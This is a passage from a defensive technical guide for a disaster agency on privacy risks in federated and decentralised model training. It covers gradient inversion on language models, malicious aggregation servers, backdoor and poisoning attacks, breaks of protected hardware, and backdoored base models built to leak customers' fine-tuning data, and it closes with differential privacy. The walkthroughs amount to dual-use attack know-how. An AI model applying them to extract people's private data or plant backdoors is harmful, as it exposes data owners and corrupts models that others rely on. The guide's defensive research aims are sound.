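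Participants normally compute one gradient from a whole batch of records, so dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives a mixture of those records. Suppose the batch also contains the record (1, 0.7, −1), with an error of 0.3. The weight gradients add up to (0.4, 0.15, 0.1) and the bias gradients to 0.5, so dividing gives (0.8, 0.3, 0.2). These values are 40% of the first record plus 60% of the second, and match neither house. The attacker doesn't know the percentages or how many records were in the batch.

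A layer has many outputs, though, and each mixes the records differently. Many networks use a step called ReLU, which replaces negative outputs with zero. When an output is zero for a record, that record adds nothing to the output's gradient. If an output is positive for only one record in the batch, division therefore gives that record exactly.

### From matching pictures to recovering text

Division doesn't work so neatly on most image models, because their early layers apply the same few weights all over the picture. Zhu and colleagues used guesswork instead. The attacker starts with random noise and a random label, computes the gradient that this invented example would produce, and adjusts both to reduce

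‖gradient of the guess − gradient from the participant‖²

When the two gradients match, the guess usually looks like the original. The attacker needs the current weights, which the combining machine and all the participants have. The method recovered small pictures almost perfectly from ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, and most of the wording of three sentences from BERT. But the researchers had altered the classifier to suit the attack, replacing ReLU with a smoother function and removing the steps that shrink the picture. All their models also had random weights, as at the start of training.

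Text is harder to recover by small adjustments, but language models allow a quicker method. The model represents each token as a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers. By the same algebra as above, the gradient for an attention layer's weights consists of mixtures of the lists for the tokens in the batch. With 100 tokens, these mixtures can point in at most 100 independent directions out of 2,000. The attacker can test every token in the vocabulary to see whether its list fits within those directions. A token that wasn't in the batch almost certainly won't fit. The test becomes useless once the batch has as many tokens as each list has numbers.

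DAGER (Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used this as a strict yes-or-no test, so small rounding errors could break it. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) turned the test into a distance that a program can reduce step by step. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many tokens the original and the reconstruction share, on a scale of 0 to 100. Storing the gradients less precisely, as many systems do to save memory, cut their score only from 99.1 to 94.5 on one language model but reduced DAGER's to zero. Modest noise didn't stop their attack either. The attack was weaker on a model that processes a whole passage at once instead of from left to right, often finding the right words but putting them in the wrong order.

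*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) focuses on larger batches of longer text. Its attack collects likely tokens, builds candidate sentences from them, and computes the gradient each sentence would produce. It then picks the few sentences whose combined gradients best match the observed one. For batches of 16 film reviews, it scored 76.4 on ROUGE-L, a stricter measure that accounts for word order, compared with 31.6 for DAGER. Li and Li also report recovering some meaningful text from batches of 128. One batch of 16 reviews took 11 to 22 minutes with the small model GPT-2 on a consumer graphics card, so the attack did not need expensive hardware.

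Many developers save money by freezing a language model and training only adapters, small blocks inserted between its layers. Participants then send updates only for the adapters. These smaller updates can still reveal training data, because an adapter can contain the kind of layer in the worked example, with weights, biases and ReLU. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) divide that layer's gradients to find which words the batch contained, then assemble the words into sentences and test these against the gradients of a second adapter.

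Chen and colleagues' attack recovered batches of 128 texts almost perfectly with Qwen2.5-7B. With GPT-2 Large, it went from near-perfect recovery at 32 texts to none at 64 on two of the three datasets. Their theorem that the attack can't recover more distinct tokens than the adapter's narrow layer has outputs explains this better than their suggestion that GPT-2 processes text from left to right, which Qwen also does. The layer had 640 outputs in the GPT-2 Large tests and 1,792 in the Qwen tests. A developer can therefore reduce the leak by using narrower adapters and larger batches. The attack also needs an adapter directly after the model's first layer, and it does not directly apply to other parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods.

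### When the combining machine cheats

All these attacks work even if the combining machine follows the rules and only observes. Its operator can learn much more by altering the weights it sends out. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with tables of numbers, the same kind of data as the agency's inspection records.

The cheating machine gives all the outputs of the first layer the same weights but different biases. Each record then has the same weighted total at every output, and each output is positive only when that total is above its own threshold. Suppose one output responds to totals above 3 and the next to totals above 4. After some rescaling, subtracting one gradient from the other leaves only the contribution of records with totals between 3 and 4. If there is only one such record, the machine can recover it by division.

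The attacker also has to know whether the gradient came from a single record. A mixture of two faces is visibly blurred, but a mixture of two household records looks like an ordinary household. To check, the attacker changes the weights of the last layer and requests another training round. The gradient from a single record changes only in length, while the gradient from a mixture also changes direction because the records now contribute in different proportions.

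In a test, the attack recovered all 2,048 income records in 11 rounds and produced no false ones. An older method took 20 rounds, even with help that a real attacker wouldn't have. After four rounds, it had found nearly 1,000 real records, but also about 430 false ones that the attacker couldn't tell from the real ones.

| Attack | Model | Batch | Recovery | Combining machine | Main assumptions |
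|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching (2019) | Altered ResNet-56; BERT | One example, or a small batch | Nearly identical pictures; most of the wording | Observes | Random weights; a smooth model |
| TIGER | Gemma-3-4B-IT | 8 passages of 16 tokens | ROUGE-1 of 92.2 | Observes | Attacker knows the number and length of passages |
| TIGER | EmbeddingGemma-300M | 16 passages of 16 tokens | ROUGE-1 of 60.3 | Observes | As above |
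| SOMP | GPT-J-6B | 16 reviews of up to 512 tokens | ROUGE-L of 76.4 | Observes | One gradient per batch, without added noise |
| Adapter attack | Qwen2.5-7B | 128 short texts | ROUGE-1 of 100 | Observes | Wide adapters, one of them after the first layer |
| Verifiable inversion | Small network for tables | 2,048 records | All, exactly | Alters the weights | Attacker knows each field's limits; participants don't check the weights |

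### Whether the attacks work outside the laboratory

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that these attacks mostly don't work in practice, at least for pictures and a machine that only observes. They attacked modern image classifiers and three object detectors, which find and label the things in a picture. All three detectors resisted when participants trained them in the usual way, but one became vulnerable when participants trained it in a mode meant for running a finished model. Classifiers resisted more as their design and training came closer to what companies use. The researchers gave the attacker the correct labels and, in some tests, only one picture per batch, both of which should have made the attack easier.

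An attack can fail because the gradient lacks the necessary information or just because the search didn't find the picture. To distinguish these cases, Valadi and colleagues started from noise and moved in a straight line towards the true picture, which is available to a tester but not an attacker. At each step they checked whether moving towards the picture improved the match more than a random move of the same size. On one detector the match changed so little along the whole path, by about one part in ten billion, that attacks using ordinary single-precision numbers failed. An agency that tests its own system with an off-the-shelf attack could easily conclude that the system is safe when the attack failed only because of rounding.

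Too much caution can also stop useful projects. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the Swedish privacy authority concluded that the weights the providers exchanged might expose patient data, and the project went no further. The authority has since become more favourable to the technique, provided that someone assesses the risks properly.

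As Valadi and colleagues acknowledge, their reassuring results don't cover that project, because its data was a table and they tested pictures. The results also don't cover attackers who have a generative model of similar pictures, or machines that alter the weights. Attacks on text have worked even under some realistic training conditions. Developers often train with dropout, which scrambles the gradient by switching off random parts of the network at each step. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that guesses which parts were off as well as the text. With dropout on and the first layer frozen, its recovery rate was up to 48.5 percentage points higher than the best earlier attack's. Participants also often take several training steps before sending anything, and Li and Li still recovered a good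 deal of text in that case.

Old advice about defences has not held up well. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues could stop their attack by deleting the smallest values in the gradient, about 20% of them. Chen and colleagues' attack still recovered about 65% of the text when they deleted 90% of the values, and about 25% when they deleted 99%.

The evidence is most reassuring about the agency's satellite pictures, which are its least private data because the vendor already sells them, and least so about its inspection records and inspectors' notes. The text experiments used public sentences, often very short ones, so they don't establish how well an attack would work on a year of real notes. The agency can find out by running the attacks on its own updates and comparing the results with the original data.

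It can also guard against altered weights. A model whose first-layer outputs all share the same weights would grade buildings very badly, so each partner could test the weights it receives on a few hundred of its own buildings before sending an update. This test wouldn't catch subtler changes, but it takes almost no extra work.

### One false update

A participant can also attack the model itself. If five participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 for some weight, the average is 10.8, although four of them agree on about 1. The hostile participant can choose the result. The honest values add up to 4, so to make the average −2, for example, it sends −14:

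(4 − 14) / 5 = −2

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this method in 2018 to plant a backdoor in a federated model in a single round. Averaging is particularly weak against backdoors because, as with poisoned documents, training on clean data does little to remove a behaviour that depends on the trigger.

The median, the middle value when the numbers are in order, is much harder to move. Here it is 1.0, and it would stay 1.0 even if the hostile participant sent a million. Other robust methods drop the highest and lowest values before averaging, or cap the size of each update. With a cap of 1.5, the five values average 1.1.

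These methods limit the damage but don't remove it. If the honest values are 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, a fifth participant can put the median anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. An attacker who pushed it to 0.9 in every round would look quite innocent, but the effect could add up over thousands of rounds. The median also fails completely if most participants are hostile, or if one attacker runs most of the accounts.

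Using a median to combine updates can also exclude honest participants whose data is unusual. Suppose that only one of the three agencies has many mud-brick houses. Its updates will differ from the other two agencies' updates, and the median will tend to exclude them, so the classifier may never learn to grade those houses. With three partners, the agencies can't use statistics to tell an unusual region from an attack, and they would do better to look at the buildings behind an unusual update.

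How often such attacks would succeed in practice is uncertain. Valadi and colleagues cite a re-evaluation by Shejwalkar and colleagues, which found that several supposedly powerful attacks did much less harm under realistic conditions. A service with millions of phones, where an attacker controls a tiny fraction, differs greatly from a group of three agencies, where one dishonest partner is a third of the total.

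### Hiding the updates also hides the poison

Secure aggregation lets the combining machine learn the sum of the updates without seeing any one of them. In the version that Bonawitz and colleagues proposed in 2017, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Say that the three agencies' updates are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and their secret numbers are 6 (first and second agency), 2.5 (first and third) and 4 (second and third). They send

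- 0.9 + 6 + 2.5 = 9.4
- 1.0 − 6 + 4 = −1.0
- 1.1 − 2.5 − 4 = −5.4

The secrets cancel, leaving the correct total of 3.0. Real systems choose the secrets from such a large range that the masked numbers reveal nothing.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, call secure aggregation a practical middle ground between sending updates openly and computing on encrypted ones, which is much slower. But it hides the individual updates, which robust aggregation needs to compare. If the third agency's update were 50, the machine could compute only the total, 51.9. It couldn't identify which agency was responsible or take a useful median, since the median of 9.4, −1.0 and −5.4 is meaningless.

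One partial remedy is for each participant to attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is below a size limit. This rules out an update of 50 but not small updates that steadily push the model in one direction. Another is to divide the participants into groups, add up each group's updates secretly and take the median of the group totals, which works with thousands of phones but not with three agencies.

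Secure aggregation also protects less against leaks than its name suggests. Two agencies that share their updates with each other can subtract them from the sum to get the third's. If each agency takes a single training step per round on 16 notes, the sum of the three updates is equivalent to the gradient of a batch of 48 notes. The attack by Li and Li could recover some text from larger batches, although it wouldn't show which agency a note came from. A dishonest combining machine can isolate one agency's update by sending the other two agencies weights that make their gradients zero. The agencies can prevent this by comparing hashes of the weights they receive.

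Three public bodies that trust one another's intentions but worry about outsiders may do best to agree on a well-protected machine that can read their updates and check them for poisoning.

### Protected hardware

A customer who rents processors has to trust the operator or use hardware that stops the operator from reading the customer's data. Some server processors from Intel and AMD can encrypt a program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Nvidia offers a similar mode on its recent data-centre chips. These modes protect data while the program is running, when disk encryption doesn't help.

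The customer also has to know that the protection is on. In remote attestation, the processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a private key that the manufacturer vouches for. The customer compares the hash with that of the program it meant to run, checks the signature, and only then sends the key that unlocks its records. A valid attestation identifies the software and the type of chip, but it doesn't show that the software is free of bugs or that the training data is clean.

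Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections. The Foreshadow attack of 2018 exploited a flaw in how Intel processors run instructions ahead of time to extract the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. Intel issued fixes. In the BadRAM attack of 2024, researchers used about $10 of equipment to make a memory module misreport its size, which let them bypass AMD's protection. AMD also issued a fix.

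The attacks of 2025 are harder to deal with. TEE.fail recovered attestation keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems by placing a device costing less than 1,000 dollars between the processor and its memory. These keys also let an attacker undermine the assurances from Nvidia's protected mode. Intel and AMD treat attacks like this, which require physical access to the machine, as outside what their products are meant to prevent.

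That may be acceptable for a large cloud company with guarded buildings and many customers to lose. The hardware still protects the agency from a curious administrator working remotely, or from another customer's malware. It offers much less protection on an open network, where the person the agency wants to keep out owns the computer and can open the case.

### Checking a stranger's work

On an open network, the organiser also has to check whether contributors did the work at all. The organiser can give the same piece of work to two computers and compare the results, but this doubles the computation. Honest results also rarely match exactly, because different processors add numbers in different orders and round them differently. If the organiser allows small differences, a dishonest contributor can submit false results that stay within the allowed margin.

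Verde, a system the company Gensyn described in 2025, fixes the order of calculations so that honest contributors get exactly the same results. If two contributors disagree about a run of 10,000 steps, a referee compares their results at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. After about 14 comparisons, the referee has found the first step where they differ and needs to recompute only part of it. This works as long as at least one contributor is honest.

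Repeating a random sample of the steps is cheaper, but it catches lazy contributors much more reliably than saboteurs. If a contributor corrupts k steps and the organiser repeats a share s of all the steps, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Someone who fakes 1,000 steps will almost certainly be caught even if the organiser repeats only a 1% sample of the training steps. But in one of the experiments by Souly and colleagues, four fully poisoned batches were enough to create a strong backdoor. With four corrupted steps and the same 1% sample, the chance of detection is about 4%. To raise it to 94%, the organiser would have to repeat half of the training.

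These checks verify that a contributor calculated correctly from the data it used, but contributors who can choose their own data can follow every instruction and still poison the model.

### Attacks inside open networks

Splitting a model into stages creates a separate leak, because each stage has to pass its activations to the next in a usable form. In *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training through Activation Inversion Attack*, Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025) showed how a contributor could use these activations to recover training text. The attacker runs public text through a similar model, records the activations, and trains a second model to turn activations back into text. The attacker then applies this second model to the activations that arrive during the real training. Secure aggregation can't prevent this, because it hides individual values by summing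 them, and the activations passed between stages aren't summed.

Contributors can also poison networks that exchange only text. In one popular kind of reinforcement learning, many computers write answers to the same questions, a scoring program rates the answers, and every model trains to produce answers like the higher-rated ones. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes a contributor who adds unwanted text to correct answers to mathematics or programming questions. The answers score well, so the other models learn the unwanted text too. In some tests, the attack success rate reached 100% in as few as 50 rounds. The paper also describes defences that check whether the shared model would plausibly have written an answer, or have another model judge it. These defences stopped up to 100% of the attacks.

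*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) reports that an attacker who held only one middle stage of a split model could plant a backdoor without seeing the dataset or the rest of the weights. The trigger word cut the share of the model's answers that met its safety standard from 80% to 6%, and the backdoor still worked in 60% of cases after further safety training. Taking a median wouldn't have helped if nobody else was computing that stage.

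The agency has no good reason to put inspection records on strangers' computers, but it might still download a base model that somebody trained on such computers. If it does, it should ask whether contributors could choose their own data, how many independent computers ran each stage, and what share of the work the organiser repeated.

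## Poisoning that makes a model leak

Someone who can add to a model's training data can sometimes find out what other people put there. The attacker plants examples, or alters the base model, so that the finished model leaks more. Separate checks for poisoning and leakage can both miss this, because the poison doesn't have to cause any wrong answers that matter, and a leakage test on a version of the model without the poison won't show the extra leakage.

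### Wrong labels that expose a correct record

Membership inference depends on a model treating a record differently if the record was in its training data, but for most records the difference is tiny. Adding more copies of the record doesn't help the attacker, because the model then memorises it whether or not the original was in the data. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) instead added copies with a wrong label.

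The leak is easiest to see in a classifier that finds the five training examples most like the input and takes the majority label. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the disaster agency trained on a certain destroyed house. The attacker adds four exact copies of the house's record, two labelled "destroyed" and two labelled "none", and a fifth copy with a tiny alteration, also labelled "none". The attacker then queries the model once with the original house. If the real record is in the data, the five closest examples are that record and the four exact copies, and "destroyed" wins three to two. If it isn't, the altered copy is the fifth closest example, and "none" wins three to two.

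Wrong labels also give the one correct record much more influence on a neural network, though the network doesn't switch so neatly. For one picture of a ship, the model's confidence in the right label was at least 99.98% whether or not it had trained on the picture. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies, the confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the real picture was in the training data and between 0% and 2.4% if it wasn't. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the model had trained on the picture.

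Tramèr's team tested the attack on 250 pictures from CIFAR-10, with about 25,000 clean pictures in each training set. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, membership inference detected 7% of members without poisoning and 59% with eight mislabelled copies of each target. A single copy raised the detection rate by a factor of 1.75. Attacking all 250 pictures at once took up to 4,000 mislabelled copies and lowered the model's accuracy from 92% to 88%, which a developer might notice, but an attacker interested in one household would need only a handful of copies.

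Ordinary records lost the most protection. Four mislabelled copies raised the detection rate from 0.1%, no better than guessing, to 43% for the 5% of pictures that had been hardest to detect. The pictures that were easiest to detect already had a detection rate of 73%, which changed little. An audit of the agency's classifier might find that only unusual buildings in small villages are at risk, but that finding would no longer hold if an outsider could add labels.

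The attacker doesn't need the exact picture either. When the researchers used a similar picture, the detection rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6. An attacker with a different satellite image of the same house might therefore succeed, although the experiment didn't test satellite images.

### Hidden attributes and secret numbers

The same method helps an attacker guess a missing fact about a person. Tramèr and colleagues trained a model to predict income from demographic records and then tried to infer each person's gender. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 1% of the women when the data was not poisoned and 30% when the attacker added 16 mislabelled copies of each record.

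Without poisoning, the attack did worse than predicting gender from the person's other details, which requires no access to the model, but with four or more poisoned copies it did better. In the warfarin study, most of the attacker's success came from general patterns that applied equally to people outside the data, whereas here poisoning made the model leak information about the particular record.

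The team also hid random six-digit numbers in the training text of small GPT-2 language models. Poisoning cut the median number of guesses needed to recover a secret number from 9,018 to 230 when the attacker inserted 64 poisoned passages and chose the words just before the secret, as someone might by sending the victim a message to answer. Poisoning helped much less when the attacker couldn't choose those words, raising the secret's average exposure from 7.4 to 9.2 bits, equivalent to about 3.5 times fewer guesses.

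### Later tests on larger language models

The models in *Truth Serum* are small by current standards. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested a related attack on four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In their scenario, a company fine-tunes a clean base model on questions and answers from many contributors, and one contributor wants to recover the others' questions.

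The attacker submits ordinary questions with correct answers as training data. For each one, they also submit a request for a question on the same topic, with the original question as the answer. The model learns to respond to such requests with questions from its training data, including those other people submitted. After the company releases the model, the attacker asks it for questions on about 400 topics and collects about 40,000 responses.

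In the best case for the attacker, 50 poisoned examples among about 5,000 clean ones raised the share of questions recovered almost word for word from 2.38% to 8.84%, or from about 120 questions to 445. In the worst case, 100 poisoned examples raised it only from 1.19% to 1.28%. A question counted as recovered if any response came close to it, so a real attacker would still have to work out which responses matched real questions.

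Screening did badly because the poisoned examples were sensible questions on the right subject. The best filter Furukawa and Oprea tried found 39% of the poisoned examples, and 63% of the examples it flagged were harmless. A language model acting as a judge found 4%.

The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker could only chat with a service whose operator later trained on the conversations. With the best-case setup above but 100 poisoned examples, the attack recovered 8.44% of the questions when the attacker submitted the examples directly and 3.49% when the attacker could only chat.

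### Base models that store a customer's records

A supplier who contributes no training examples can still prepare a base model to leak a customer's fine-tuning data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered a model's weights so that later fine-tuning would write some of the customer's examples into them. They call each altered unit a data trap.

As in gradient inversion, dividing a unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the input. The supplier can't see the gradients, but it knows the original weights and bias, so it can divide the change in the weights by the change in the bias. In normal training this fails because thousands of later examples change the same weights. A data trap avoids this by shutting off after its first use.

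Suppose the supplier sets a trap's weights to (4, −1, 2) and its bias to −3, and scales all inputs to lie between 0 and 1. The record (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) gives 2 − 0.2 + 1.8 − 3 = 0.6. This is positive, so the trap responds. The supplier has arranged for a large error, so that the learning rate times the error is 10, say. The update subtracts 10 times the record from the weights and 10 from the bias, which leaves weights of (−1, −3, −7) and a bias of −13. No input between 0 and 1 can now make the output positive, so the trap never responds again and later examples leave it alone. At the end of training, the supplier calculates

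(−5, −2, −9) / −10 = (0.5, 0.2, 0.9)

Large models process text and pictures in pieces, so a single trap would catch only one word or one patch. Feng and Tramèr linked traps into groups so that each group responded to all the pieces of the same example. They recovered recognisable greyscale pictures from an image model and nearly complete sentences from BERT.

The traps sometimes fail. If two examples in the same batch set off the same trap, it stores a mixture of them. If the model classifies the captured example correctly, the update pushes the trap further open, which can ruin training in a large model. With n classes, the chance of this is about 1 in n, so with the agency's four grades roughly a quarter of the traps would go wrong this way. The researchers kept the number of traps below the number of classes and reported only runs in which the model stayed useful. Their altered models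 were also less accurate than clean ones. They tested only fine-tuning that updates every weight and left methods such as LoRA for later work.

How much training data the supplier can recover depends on its access to the fine-tuned model. It needs the weights to extract whole examples from a large model. If it can only query the model, it can still design the base model to reveal with certainty whether the customer trained on one known record. It can also reconstruct examples from a simple model with fewer than 10,000 queries, if the service accepts arbitrary numbers as input. Differential privacy limits the leak, but in these experiments the attacker learned almost as much as the mathematical limit allowed, so a loose limit gives little protection if the base model is untrusted.

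In a separate paper with a more modest aim, also called *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) poisoned image and language base models, which made membership inference on the fine-tuned versions more precise. The attack needed only query access. The researchers suggest that model makers publish checksums, which would help against altered copies but not against a dishonest maker.

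### Recovering a customer's data by asking for it

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that the publisher of a language model could recover much of a customer's fine-tuning data from the model's ordinary text answers. Before release, the publisher trains the model to answer a secret instruction with a question from its training data that starts with a given word. After the customer fine-tunes the model on private questions and answers, the same instruction makes it repeat the customer's questions.

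The publisher can guess the opening words, since people start most questions in the same few ways. The 50 most common opening words from public datasets covered 88.5% of the questions in one test set and 96.4% in the other. The publisher can also plant a second, meaningless password to find out which public services run on its model.

In tests on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private questions word for word. When the researchers gave the attacker the questions' real opening words and how often each occurred, the figure rose to 94.9%. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the attack recovered 39.6%, compared with less than 10% without the backdoor. The backdoored models did about as well as clean ones on general tests.

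Most of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tried were little use:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to repeat its training questions, to see if it obeys | Exposed a backdoor that used a plain-English instruction, but not one that used nonsense words |
| Fine-tuning for longer | Increased the leak |
| LoRA, or storing the weights less precisely | Made little difference |
| Adding safety training | Caused a few more refusals, which the attacker could discard |
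| Differential privacy | Stopped the leak, but cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6% |
| Training on the answers only | Cut the average match with real questions from 29.8% to 5.2% |

The last defence, training the model to predict only the answers, is easy to apply and deserves more prominence than it has in the paper. The attack works because many training programs also teach the model to predict the customer's questions. This was the default in version 0.15.1 of TRL, a popular tool from Hugging Face, so a developer may be doing it without having chosen to. Training on answers alone protects only the questions. If the agency trained a model to turn brief requests into full inspection reports, the private details would be in the answers. The defence is also weaker against poisoned contributions. When Furukawa and Oprea trained on answers only, less leaked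 overall, but poisoning still increased the leak in most of their tests.

The 76.3% figure may not hold for other data. Furukawa and Oprea reran the attack for comparison and recovered between 0.22% and 4.52% of the questions, even though they accepted near matches. In four of their eight tests, the prepared model leaked less than a clean model fine-tuned on the same data. They used mathematics and programming questions and trained for three passes through the data, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained for five passes and found that more passes increased the leak. Zhang's team also reports success on mathematics questions, but the figures in that table are identical to those for their finance questions, which looks like a copying error. In a separate experiment in the same paper, they did recover mathematics questions well. The two teams' results differ so much that the agency would need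 to measure the leak on its own data.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

All these results come from researchers who attacked models they had trained themselves. They show that the attacks are possible, but not that any supplier or contributor has carried one out. They are also poor evidence that nobody has, because the researchers weren't looking for real cases and a victim might never notice one. The poisoned language models scored normally on general tests, and the later theft would appear in a log as a large number of odd questions.

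The attacks also differ in how much they require of the attacker. Mislabelling a few records requires only an account and some knowledge of the target. Data traps require considerable skill, and the supplier has to persuade people to use a somewhat worse model and then obtain the results.

### Pairs of inventory rows

The agency's inventory treats each component separately. It lists the volunteer map labels as causing almost no privacy harm, because they are public, and the base model's makers as seeing no agency data unless the download runs hidden code. Both entries understate the risk if an outsider who can change the labels or the base model can also see the finished model or its answers. The agency should therefore check what each person who can change a component can see later.

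| What an outsider can change | What the same outsider can see | What the pair makes possible | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer map labels | Confidence scores from the public service | Learning whether a household asked for an inspection | Allowing one label per building and settling conflicts before training |
| Base model | Finished weights, if the agency publishes them | Reading inspection records out of the weights | Keeping the weights private |
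| Base language model | Answers from a public assistant | Recovering inspectors' notes | Training on answers only, if the notes are in the questions |
| Users' questions, if the agency trains on them | Answers from the retrained assistant | Recovering other users' questions | Not training on users' questions |
| One partner's records | The shared weights | Identifying records from the other partners | Having another partner check a sample of the labels |

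Secure aggregation wouldn't protect the partners in the last row, because a dishonest partner can follow the protocol and still supply bad labels. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with two parties that each supplied half of the data. One gave all its pictures the same label, which raised the detection rate for the other party's records from 9% to 16% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With three agencies, a dishonest one would control about a third of the data, so the effect might be smaller.

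The first row is the easiest to test. The agency can make a private copy of the training set and add eight mislabelled copies of each of several hundred inspection records already in it, and of each of an equal number of records kept out of training. It then retrains the classifier and repeats the membership test on both groups. If the detection rate rises sharply, the agency shouldn't rely on its original audit until outsiders can no longer add such copies to the training set.

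## Limiting what a model can reveal

If an audit finds that the damage classifier leaks information about its training data, the disaster agency can put less information into training, return less from the finished service, or train with differential privacy. The first two take little effort, and each stops some attacks. Differential privacy makes the classifier less accurate, but it limits what the model can reveal, even under future attacks.

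### Cheap measures

The agency should first drop any field the classifier doesn't need. If the classifier grades buildings almost as well without the occupancy field, the agency can remove it. An attacker then can't recover a building's occupancy by trying both values in a query, but may still be able to infer it from other fields.

Removing duplicates mainly helps language models. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) cites earlier studies in which models almost never memorised a passage that occurred only once. A search for exact copies will not match two inspectors' reports on the same house, so the agency should also compare addresses.

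The public service could return "destroyed" without the 97.3% confidence score. This stops the simplest membership test, which relies on the score, but an attacker can measure confidence indirectly. The attacker submits a picture of a house, then makes it gradually darker or noisier until the grade changes. Changing the grade usually takes a larger alteration if the model trained on the picture, so the attacker can use the size of the alteration in place of the hidden score. Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in 2021 that such label-only attacks can do about as well as attacks that use scores.

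Hiding scores makes each attack take more queries, so query limits help somewhat. With scores visible, a single query per house may be enough, and the limit does little. If a label-only test takes 2,000 queries per house and each account gets 50 a day, one account needs 40 days to test one house, though an attacker can shorten this by opening more accounts.

For a language model, the agency can block answers that repeat its training text. This filter misses paraphrases, and it can also reveal training text. If the service refuses whenever an answer matches an inspector's note, an attacker can get the model to write a guessed sentence and learn from the refusal that the guess was right.

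Hiding scores, limiting queries and filtering answers all stop working once somebody has the weights.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Training uses random numbers, so the same program and data can produce many different models. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the chance of each outcome. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. As Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, set out the definition, every set S of possible results must satisfy

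P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

The privacy budget is ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε gives more privacy. δ (delta) allows for rare outcomes that exceed the limit, and developers usually set it far below one divided by the number of records. If both were zero, no record could affect the model, so it would learn nothing.

S can be any outcome, including "the attacker's program identifies this house as a member". The limit therefore covers every attack on the model, even by someone who has the weights and unlimited computing power. Nothing anyone does with the model afterwards can weaken the limit unless they use the original data again.

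Differential privacy's guarantee compares a model trained on a record with one trained without it. Near and Darais (2023) explain in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that any harm from a differentially private analysis could have happened without the person's data. The guarantee therefore wouldn't prevent someone from guessing a house's occupancy if the guess works equally well for houses outside the training set. The guidelines, drafted for the US standards institute NIST, became final in March 2025.

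### Private gradient descent

The usual method, from a 2016 paper by Abadi and colleagues, changes ordinary training in a few places. The program

1. picks a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion;
2. computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch;
3. clips each gradient, which means shrinking it to length C if it is longer than C;
4. adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise, with standard deviation σ × C, to every number in the total;
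5. divides by the batch size and moves the weights;
6. counts the privacy cost so far, and stops when it reaches the budget.

If the clipping limit C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays the same. Each record can then change the sum of the gradients by at most 1, and adding noise of a similar size hides whether any one record was in the training data.

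The simplest way to combine privacy budgets is to add them. If the agency trains two models on the same records with budgets of 1 and 2, the combined budget is at most 3. Adding the budgets of thousands of training steps would give a total too high to be useful, so programs called accountants calculate a much tighter bound. Their calculation depends on each record being randomly left out of most batches. If the training program only shuffles the records, the reported ε may be wrong.

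Clipping and noise both reduce accuracy. Clipping affects unusual records most, because the model predicts them badly and their gradients are large. The classifier may therefore get worse at grading a rare building type. The noise stays the same size while the useful gradient shrinks near the end of training. Ren and Zhang prove, for a simplified kind of loss and a fixed learning rate, that their upper bound on the error levels off above zero however long training lasts. Doubling the noise quadruples that level.

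Larger batches help because step 5 divides the noise by the batch size. When σ and C are both 1, each number in the average gradient has noise of 0.01 for a batch of 100 and 0.001 for a batch of 1,000.

The three partner agencies also have to decide who adds the noise. If the machine that combines their updates adds it, they must trust that machine with the updates. With secure aggregation, each partner can add noise with a third of the total variance to its own update. Two partners working together could then subtract their own noise, leaving the third with less protection than the stated privacy budget.

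### Record, person or organisation

The definition protects one record, but the developer decides what counts as a record. If each inspection is a record, the limit for a household with three inspections is 3ε. The agency could instead treat each household as one record by combining its inspections into one gradient before clipping, or by keeping only the latest inspection. This choice matters even more for location records, because one person makes many journeys.

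The unit of protection could also be a whole organisation, which would hide whether a partner agency took part. But with only three partners, the model would have to come out nearly the same without a third of its data, so it would probably be useless.

Near and Darais point out that two guarantees with the same ε and δ are not directly comparable if their units differ, so a supplier's claim of "ε = 2" is incomplete unless it names the unit.

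### What a budget means for a household

Suppose an attack wrongly flags a share f of the households that were not in the training data. Ignoring δ, the definition limits the share of members it can correctly flag to

e^ε × f

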